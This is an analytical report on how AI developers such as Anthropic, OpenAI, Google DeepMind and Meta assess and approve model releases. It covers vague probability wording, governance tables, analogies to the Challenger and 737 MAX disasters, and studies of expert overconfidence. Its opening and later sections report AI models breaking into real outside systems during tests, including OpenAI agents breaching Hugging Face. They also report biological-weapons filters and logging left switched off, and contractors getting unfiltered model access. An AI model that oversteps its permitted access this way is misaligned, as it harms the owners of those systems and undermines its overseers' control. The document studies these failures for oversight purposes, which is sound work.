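Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts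 and found nothing else as serious.

These cases weaken the argument that Anthropic would have noticed if Claude wanted to cause a catastrophe, though they do not show that Claude wanted to. Suppose the chance of dangerous misalignment was 10% before anyone looked for it. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1.1% if Anthropic would detect such misalignment 90% of the time, but only to about 5.3% if it would detect it half the time. The cases could therefore justify a higher grade even if they revealed nothing about the model's aims. Anthropic seems to have been right to raise the grade, but too generous to its own arguments in saying that they still supported the old one.

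Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic graded the overall risk as "very low" but separately graded one part of it, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low". The overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

The decision was also close. In a review included in the report, a Claude model with access to internal discussions described the new grade as "genuinely contested inside the company", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Senior people had argued on both sides. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call the risk "medium", but he pointed out that Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". So the senior staff may have disagreed about the danger, or only about what to call it.

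### What people mean by "unlikely"

People can agree on a probability phrase and still mean different odds by it, as intelligence agencies found long ago. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a later experiment, 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in their probability words. They mostly agreed about "better than even" and disagreed widely about the other phrases.

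Publishing definitions of probability terms does not always stop readers from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked volunteers to interpret such terms in sentences from the panel's reports. The volunteers' estimates were much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult the definitions. Their estimates improved when the researchers put the numbers next to the words in each sentence.

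Official scales also define the same word differently. The climate panel uses "unlikely" for anything up to 33%, whereas American intelligence agencies use it for 20% to 45%. An expert who moved from one field to the other might have to describe the same estimate in different words.

The differences grow when someone combines several claims. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each of which a company calls "unlikely". A reader who takes the word to mean 5% would put the chance of all three at 0.05³, or about 0.01%, and conclude that the danger is negligible. A reader who takes it to mean 35% would put the chance at 0.35³, or about 4%, which is more than 300 times greater, although both readers accept every claim in the argument.

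Companies could avoid much of this by giving rough numbers. The funder Open Philanthropy asked experts reviewing a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to give probabilities even for loosely worded claims. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* said that rough figures were preferable to words such as "plausible" and "unlikely". Companies can give ranges to address the usual objection that numbers make guesses look precise.

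Anthropic estimated the risk from new kinds of biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range was about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the same figures give for ten groups.

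The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate is very uncertain, but critics can at least dispute each step. Mowshowitz thought the figure for use or release was far too low given the history of accidents. He also noted that Anthropic believes attempts are probably already under way, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1% to 10%.

Even a "low" risk can be serious. One in 50 per decade, the top of Anthropic's range, is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic estimates that even a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage each year, and it thinks a new weapon could be at least ten times as damaging. Even at 0.2% a year, the expected damage from such a weapon would therefore be at least twice that of the COVID-19 example. AI would be responsible for only part of this damage, but even a small part would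 be a lot to accept.

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for these weapons. The Next Web reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been hard for Anthropic to deny that they had crossed the old one.

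### A filter that was not running

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its earlier judgments had rested on a factual mistake. It had introduced biological-weapons filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had held some 133 million exchanges there. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed misuse. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers it worries about.

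Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

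That is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse. Even if the scan missed half of all serious cases, it would have had only about a 3% chance of missing all of them if there had been five. But if there had been only one, it would have had a 50% chance of missing it, and one successful user could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The gap also undermined the February Risk Report, which Anthropic wrote while the filters were still off. Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk in February from "very low" to "low". Better probability estimates would not have prevented this mistake, because nobody had asked whether the platforms posed a risk. If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 5% of all dangerous requests never reach it, about 6% get through, while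 tests of the filter alone would still show 1%.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undetected. It had already found another on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks.

### Writing towards a conclusion

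The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers usually know which conclusion they want. The standard example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, wrote in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire. He concluded that the people responsible had wasted that chance because they assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe and treated the work as a formality.

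Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages this. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

The criticism applies to some of Anthropic's reasoning. The company cites its experience with earlier models as evidence that the current ones are safe, much as the Nimrod team relied on past flights. The analogy is imperfect, since Anthropic also tests each new model extensively. But its models change much faster than an aircraft does, which makes experience with earlier versions less informative. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic had published the best arguments it could find, and reading them made him modestly less confident that the risk was low.

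Defenders of safety cases can reply that a company without a written argument has the same biases, but outsiders cannot find them. Critics could attack Anthropic's claims one by one only because Anthropic had set them out. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to rename them "risk cases", make them shorter, and have the people who know the system write them.

A company can also assign someone to attack the argument. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from Anthropic says a separate team inside the company checked the facts and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion, as did METR.

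For the August report, Anthropic had Mythos 5 check the draft for omissions and misrepresentations, using internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 mentioned the dispute over the grade in this review. It wrote that the misalignment section was largely faithful but that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also found that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment.

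Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. Publishing the review alongside the report helps readers discount the reassuring passages. But Anthropic released the report without making those improvements, so the review did little to correct the report's argument. A Claude model is also an awkward judge of whether Claude models are safe, as the review acknowledged.

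### Risks that others pose anyway

A company may accept a risk because withholding its model would barely reduce it. A model's marginal risk is the amount it adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success using rival models and a 2.1% chance once a new model is available. The absolute risk is 2.1%, but withholding the new model would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points.

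OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with open-weight models that people could already download, and found that it might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The comparison was relevant because an attacker could have used one of the other models instead.

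The reasoning works for one decision at a time but can fail when everybody relies on it. Suppose five companies each offer a model that would give an attacker a 2% chance of success, and the attacker would have no chance without one of these models. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make no difference, yet together they are responsible for the whole risk.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each new model raises the risk by 10% compared with those already available, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), even though no single increase looks serious. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem because OpenAI compares every model with the tools available in 2021. However, its rule that it may relax safeguards after a rival's release is open to the same problem, because the point of comparison moves each time a rival lowers its standards.

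A company's releases also affect what its rivals can do. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that other developers train models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their work, pick up Anthropic's research ideas and attract investment because of its success. Part of the risk from rivals therefore results from Anthropic's earlier decisions, and a comparison that takes today's rivals as given will understate the risk Anthropic adds.

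Anthropic assesses both absolute and marginal risk, and it needs its board's approval when marginal risk is decisive. It justifies the remaining risk by citing benefits such as its support for safety legislation, its delayed release of Mythos Preview, and the information it publishes. It concludes that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweigh the risks. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these claims but doubts that the company can be objective about them. Most of these benefits come from Anthropic being a leading developer, whichever model it releases next. They could be used to defend almost any release, so they help little in deciding whether a particular model's risk is acceptable.

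## Who approves a release, and under what pressures

After staff have judged a model's capabilities, safeguards and residual risk, someone has to approve the release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published some account of how they approve releases, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) is fairly specific about the process.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
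|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the assessment | Internal specialists | Staff, in separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Not named | Staff under the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Reviews it | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Research or product teams, and others as needed |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Chief executive or a delegate | Launch Review forum | Chief AI Officer |
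| Oversees or is told | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Not stated | Board |
| Can overrule | Nobody named | Board | Not stated | Nobody named |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent body in the table. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and they can choose a majority of its board. But Anthropic informs the trust and the board about a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. The trust and the board have to approve a report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy does not specify who decides whether it does, but the task probably falls to the RSO, whose duties include interpreting the policy.

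The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can conflict, because the same person approves releases, proposes changes to the policy and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post: Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. A co-founder has enough influence to stop a launch, but also has a lot to lose if the company falls behind its competitors.

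Anthropic requires this full procedure only for Risk Reports. If it releases a model between reports, the RSO must still approve the decision, and Anthropic must publish an analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy does not require the same round of internal criticism for that analysis.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than its central place in the process suggests. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release. Leadership also appoints members for one-year terms, so those who want another term depend on the executives they advise. It also picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI's board has an explicit power to reverse a release decision, which Anthropic's policy does not give its board, but OpenAI does not appear to have reported any case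 in which the board used it. OpenAI says the board of its Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks for European purposes.

Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the laboratory's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on the longer-term development of AI. Neither document explains who sits on the forum or who could overrule it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest version, calls the three-sentence governance section "thin", which seems fair.

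At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first decide how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Under one passage of Meta's framework, either of them can then approve its release, but under another, the Chief AI Officer must approve it. The difference may not matter much, because the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also leads the development of Meta's models.

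### Using a model before its release

Approval at launch comes too late for some risks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. A committee that met only to approve releases would not have reviewed that model before the damage occurred.

Google's rules for internal use depend on the type of risk. If a model crosses a threshold for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, Google's safeguards must be judged good enough before outsiders get access, but not before its own staff use the model. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to protect against misuse by staff. If a model crosses a threshold for AI research or misalignment, the governance function also has to approve "high-risk internal deployments", but not further development of the model.

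OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. When it wrote its framework in April 2025, it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, although it had already found that Astra might be Critical.

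OpenAI has since argued for earlier decisions. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework for these practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with containment during research and alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. Earlier decisions better match where the recent incidents happened, but a documentation requirement doesn't settle who can stop a training run after reading the documents.

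Anthropic reviews many of its decisions to use models internally after it has made them. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next Risk Report must also discuss how it decided to use such models and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This should help the company learn, but its staff may have relied on the model for months by the time the report appears.

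External testing does not always finish before a company starts using a model widely in-house. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said outsiders had finished their tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence before broad internal use, while another said its external safety tests had finished only afterwards.

### Deadlines, rivals and share sales

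A company earns the revenue from a release, but the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. This can distort a decision even if everybody is honest about the evidence. Under the precautionary rule set out earlier, a company should add safeguards at a 1% chance of danger if a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the company would pay for only a twentieth of the harm from a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers, and counted only its own losses, a miss would cost it about five times as much as a false alarm. It would then wait to add safeguards until the chance of danger reached about 17%.

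Employees who own shares have a similar incentive. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, and a catastrophe would harm them too, so it would be too cynical to treat their assessments as marketing. But they might reasonably hesitate longer over a finding that would delay a launch.

The best-known complaint about deadlines concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them but was not the best way to do it.

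The tests may well have produced the right result. In the system card OpenAI published that August, GPT-4o's highest rating was a borderline "medium" for persuasion, and the framework then in force allowed release at that level. The complaint is still serious, because a company that has already planned the party clearly expects to approve the release, and testers who found a problem late in the week would have had to disrupt everyone's plans.

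In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation and other improvements had made its testing more efficient. This explanation is plausible for question-and-answer tests, which a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for trials with human participants or for judging ambiguous results, which still takes people time.

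A company can also skip the approval step. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it.

Share sales add another deadline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while streamlining before a planned share sale. OpenAI denied this and said it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects,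 but the accounts differ over whether a team still exists.

The reorganisation could affect sign-off even if nobody lost a job. Separate specialists may each know their subject better, but somebody has to assess dangers that span two subjects, such as an autonomous model with strong hacking skills. That makes the Safety Advisory Group and the head of safety more important. Still, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical a month later, so commercial pressure did not determine every judgment.

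Anthropic faced a similar accusation in November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic had already defended that decision by pointing to less careful rivals. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including some who want AI to develop faster. The statement criticises Anthropic's strategy but does not identify a release the company should have refused, so it is weak evidence about the quality of its release decisions.

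### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had kept rubber O-rings from sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged them sharply on a conference call. Thiokol asked for a break, and during it one manager told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote.

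Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove it was safe. AI companies can reverse the burden of proof in the same way without noticing. For example, when Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, it asked only the five people with worrying answers to explain their answers.

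The engineers also presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had launched in warm weather, so the effect of cold looked uncertain. The commission compared all 24 earlier flights and found damage on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 0.3%. Thiokol had these figures before the launch, but nobody compared them this way.

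The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could expect to lose only one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches. It lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would be about 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

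That gap is the best reason to ask who produced an estimate and how many people passed it on before somebody approved it. AI companies could easily have the same problem, since a chief executive reads a summary of tests that other people ran. But the comparison does not show that AI engineers are right whenever they disagree with managers. Thiokol's engineers knew of a specific failure mechanism and had data from two dozen flights of nearly identical hardware. AI staff have no comparable record of catastrophes and near misses to check their estimates against, and senior people at Anthropic disagreed about whether the misalignment risk was "low" or "very low".

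NASA also needed less time. Waiting a few hours or days for warmer weather would have sharply reduced the danger. An AI company may need months to improve its safeguards, and rivals will keep releasing models in the meantime. The company therefore has more to lose from a delay, and the people who recommend one probably face more pressure than those at Thiokol did.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers and engineers had both seen O-ring damage for years and gradually come to accept it, because each damaged shuttle returned safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and disputed the simpler story that reckless managers had overruled wise engineers. The same thing can happen at AI companies when a model passes a warning line and nothing bad follows. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 crossed Anthropic's line on virology questions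 before Opus 4 did, and OpenAI retired its main tests for High cyber capability after its models saturated them. There were good technical reasons to discount those results, but the engineers who accepted O-ring damage also had technical reasons.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf, as American law allowed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to them.

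Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had a rival aircraft on sale. It also wanted to keep pilot training cheap, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX. Drawing attention to MCAS, the aircraft's new flight-control software, would have made such training more likely. MCAS was originally able to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and key FAA officials did not know of the change.

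The House transportation committee's 2020 report describes how the delegation failed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

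AI companies' assessors are in a similar position, since they judge a product whose success pays their salaries. Their position is worse in that no American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, whereas Boeing's employees had a legal duty to a regulator that could take back the work it had delegated. An AI assessor who objects can also appeal only to phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", while the standard in aviation is that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

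The comparison fails in another respect. Independent engineers with all the evidence could have found the weakness in MCAS, because they knew how to analyse a system that depends on one sensor. Independent AI experts might see everything a company has and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Taking the decision away from the company would reduce the conflict of interest but would not resolve that scientific uncertainty.

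Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who put undue pressure on them face penalties. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report a breach of its policy, but the policy has no similar ban on pressuring the people who write a risk assessment.

### Channels for dissent

Anthropic has the most detailed published arrangements for staff who object. They can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and can choose between the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which gives them information they would need to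 raise an objection.

At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about the framework and ask for a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Meta is still developing its procedure. It plans to accept anonymous reports and forbid retaliation, but every report will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks one of them wrongly approved a model would therefore be complaining to that same person, although Meta's internal governance function would also receive the report.

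Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on catastrophic risk. The company must update the person who made the report every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter. These rules are useful for reporting a specific danger or a broken promise, but less useful for ordinary disagreements over judgment. An expert who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, when the approved report implies 1%, probably has no violation to report.

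Companies do not appear to publish how many reports they receive through these channels or what happens to them. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who gave up on internal routes or left. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to raise risks with the public, which they said confidentiality agreements prevented. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares for this reason. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

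OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. He said the memo contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied that it did. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but employees who heard about the dispute may have become warier of writing to the board.

Thiokol's engineers had been able to object as well. Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing six months before the accident that a joint failure could destroy a shuttle. On the evening before the launch, the engineers took their objections directly to NASA officials, but the senior officials who gave final approval never learned of them. Anthropic guards against this failure by sending internal criticism of a Risk Report, with the report itself, to the chief executive and the RSO, and then to the board and the trust. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory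 Group's decision and reasoning, but its framework does not require the chair to pass on the views of members who disagreed.

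## How accurate expert judgment is in other fields

AI companies have made too few release decisions with known outcomes for anyone to say how often the people making them are right, but researchers have tested experts in other fields by asking them questions with known answers or by waiting to see whether their predictions came true. Experts usually know much more about their subject than other people do, but most are too sure of what they know.

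### How often the truth surprises experts

In a common test, experts give ranges that they think have a 90% chance of containing an unknown quantity. A well-calibrated expert, whose stated confidence matches how often they are right, should miss the true value about 10% of the time. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that experts typically miss it about half the time. They asked IT professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the university, so that each group knew one subject much better than the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the true value but were also narrower, so they missed it about as often as the novices' ranges did.

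Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, has collected studies in which specialists hired to estimate real unknowns, such as how fast ice sheets will melt, also answered test questions from their own field. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) pools 49 of these studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Only 140 of the experts (26%) passed a statistical test that about 95% of well-calibrated experts should pass. Most of the experts answered only 10 to 15 questions, and a test that short detects only large errors, so those who failed were probably far from calibrated.

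Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, show how 20 experts did on 16 questions in one of these studies, about ice sheets. The truth fell outside the experts' 90% ranges in at least 128 of the 320 cases, or 40%, when it should have done so in about 32. One expert missed 12 times and another only once or twice. Across all 49 studies, the true values were similarly concentrated at the extremes of the experts' ranges. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 ranges from Cooke's collection and found that overconfidence varied significantly between studies, experts and questions, which means no single correction would suit everyone.

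National security officials tend to be overconfident, even though they deal with uncertainty for a living. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian security officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

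These were quick answers to a survey, and more careful work can produce different results. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. AI companies use both kinds of judgment. A Risk Report, which several people draft and review over weeks, is more like the Canadian analysts' work, but Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to Friedman's survey.

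An estimate given as a wide range can still be overconfident. Anthropic estimated that an attempt to make a new biological weapon would have a 1% to 10% chance of success. If Anthropic meant that it was 90% sure the true figure lay in this range, and its staff are about as well calibrated as the ice-sheet experts, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure lies outside it.

### Status and accuracy

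A company that wants good judgments might ask its most senior or respected experts. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea at six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and their colleagues to do, then answered five to ten factual questions about their field. They agreed closely about who would do best, with a correlation of 0.85 between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them. The correlation was high even at workshops where most participants knew each other only from one-minute introductions.

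These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. At the six workshops, the correlation between a person's status and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that respected experts did better. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and five of the six after discussion were negative. The study therefore rules out a strong link at most of the workshops, but respected experts may still be slightly more accurate.

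Later studies also found little link between people's credentials and the accuracy of their judgments. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) tested 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their titles, ages and employers made no clear difference to how well they did, though people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) found no relationship between education, publications or experience and success at predicting which research findings would hold up. The more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

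Some experts are better judges than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel to see how much their scores would differ by luck alone. The real differences were much larger, and the probability that they arose by chance was less than one in a million. A company can therefore find its best judges by testing them, but probably not by reading their CVs. Anthropic relied on one expert's two-day assessment in ruling out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4. It had the expert's credentials but, as far as outsiders know, no record of their accuracy.

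### Long-range political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. Events they considered impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they considered certain did not happen. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more accurate than those who relied on one big theory.

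Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The organisers also put the top 2% of forecasters into teams, and these "superforecasters" stayed well ahead in later years, so they had not just been lucky. Participants as a whole were still moderately overconfident. Events they gave a 95% chance happened closer to 85% of the time.

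The project shows that selecting and training forecasters improves accuracy, at least on precise questions that are mostly settled within a year. With such questions, the organisers had enough results to identify the best forecasters, and the forecasters had a chance to learn. The question of whether a new model will contribute to a catastrophe is more like those in Tetlock's earlier study, and nobody has shown that superforecasters can answer it well.

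### Different answers to the same case

Experts can also disagree with each other far more than their employers realise. In an example from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), an insurance company gave the same realistic cases to a number of its underwriters, who each set a premium independently. Executives generally expect two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average. The typical difference was 55%, which is the gap between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. For the staff who valued claims, it was 43%.

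This unwanted variation is called noise, and the exercise is called a noise audit. An organisation can run one without knowing the right answers, because the audit only compares the answers with each other. This makes it unusually well suited to AI companies, which may never learn the right answer. A company could give several qualified people the same test results and ask each of them separately for the probability that the model is over a threshold. No AI company appears to have published such an exercise.

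Noise contributes to error in the same way as bias does:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a group's estimates are 10 percentage points too low on average (bias) and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points (noise). The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. Removing the bias completely would reduce it to 400, while halving the noise would reduce it to 200. Noise can also determine a release decision. If a company should add safeguards once the chance of danger exceeds 1%, and its reviewers' estimates range from 0.3% to 3%, the decision depends on which reviewer it asks.

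Individuals are inconsistent too. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, the researcher Lewis Goldberg built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because with a formula the same scores always produce the same answer. AI companies would struggle to copy this method, since Goldberg had data on 861 patients and a company releases only a handful of major models a year.

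### Biases that could affect a release

A bias pushes many people's judgments in the same direction, so asking more people does not remove it. With anchoring, for example, people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and then asking them to estimate the price. The estimates from this group can be expected to average about $35,000 more than those of people first asked about $30,000.

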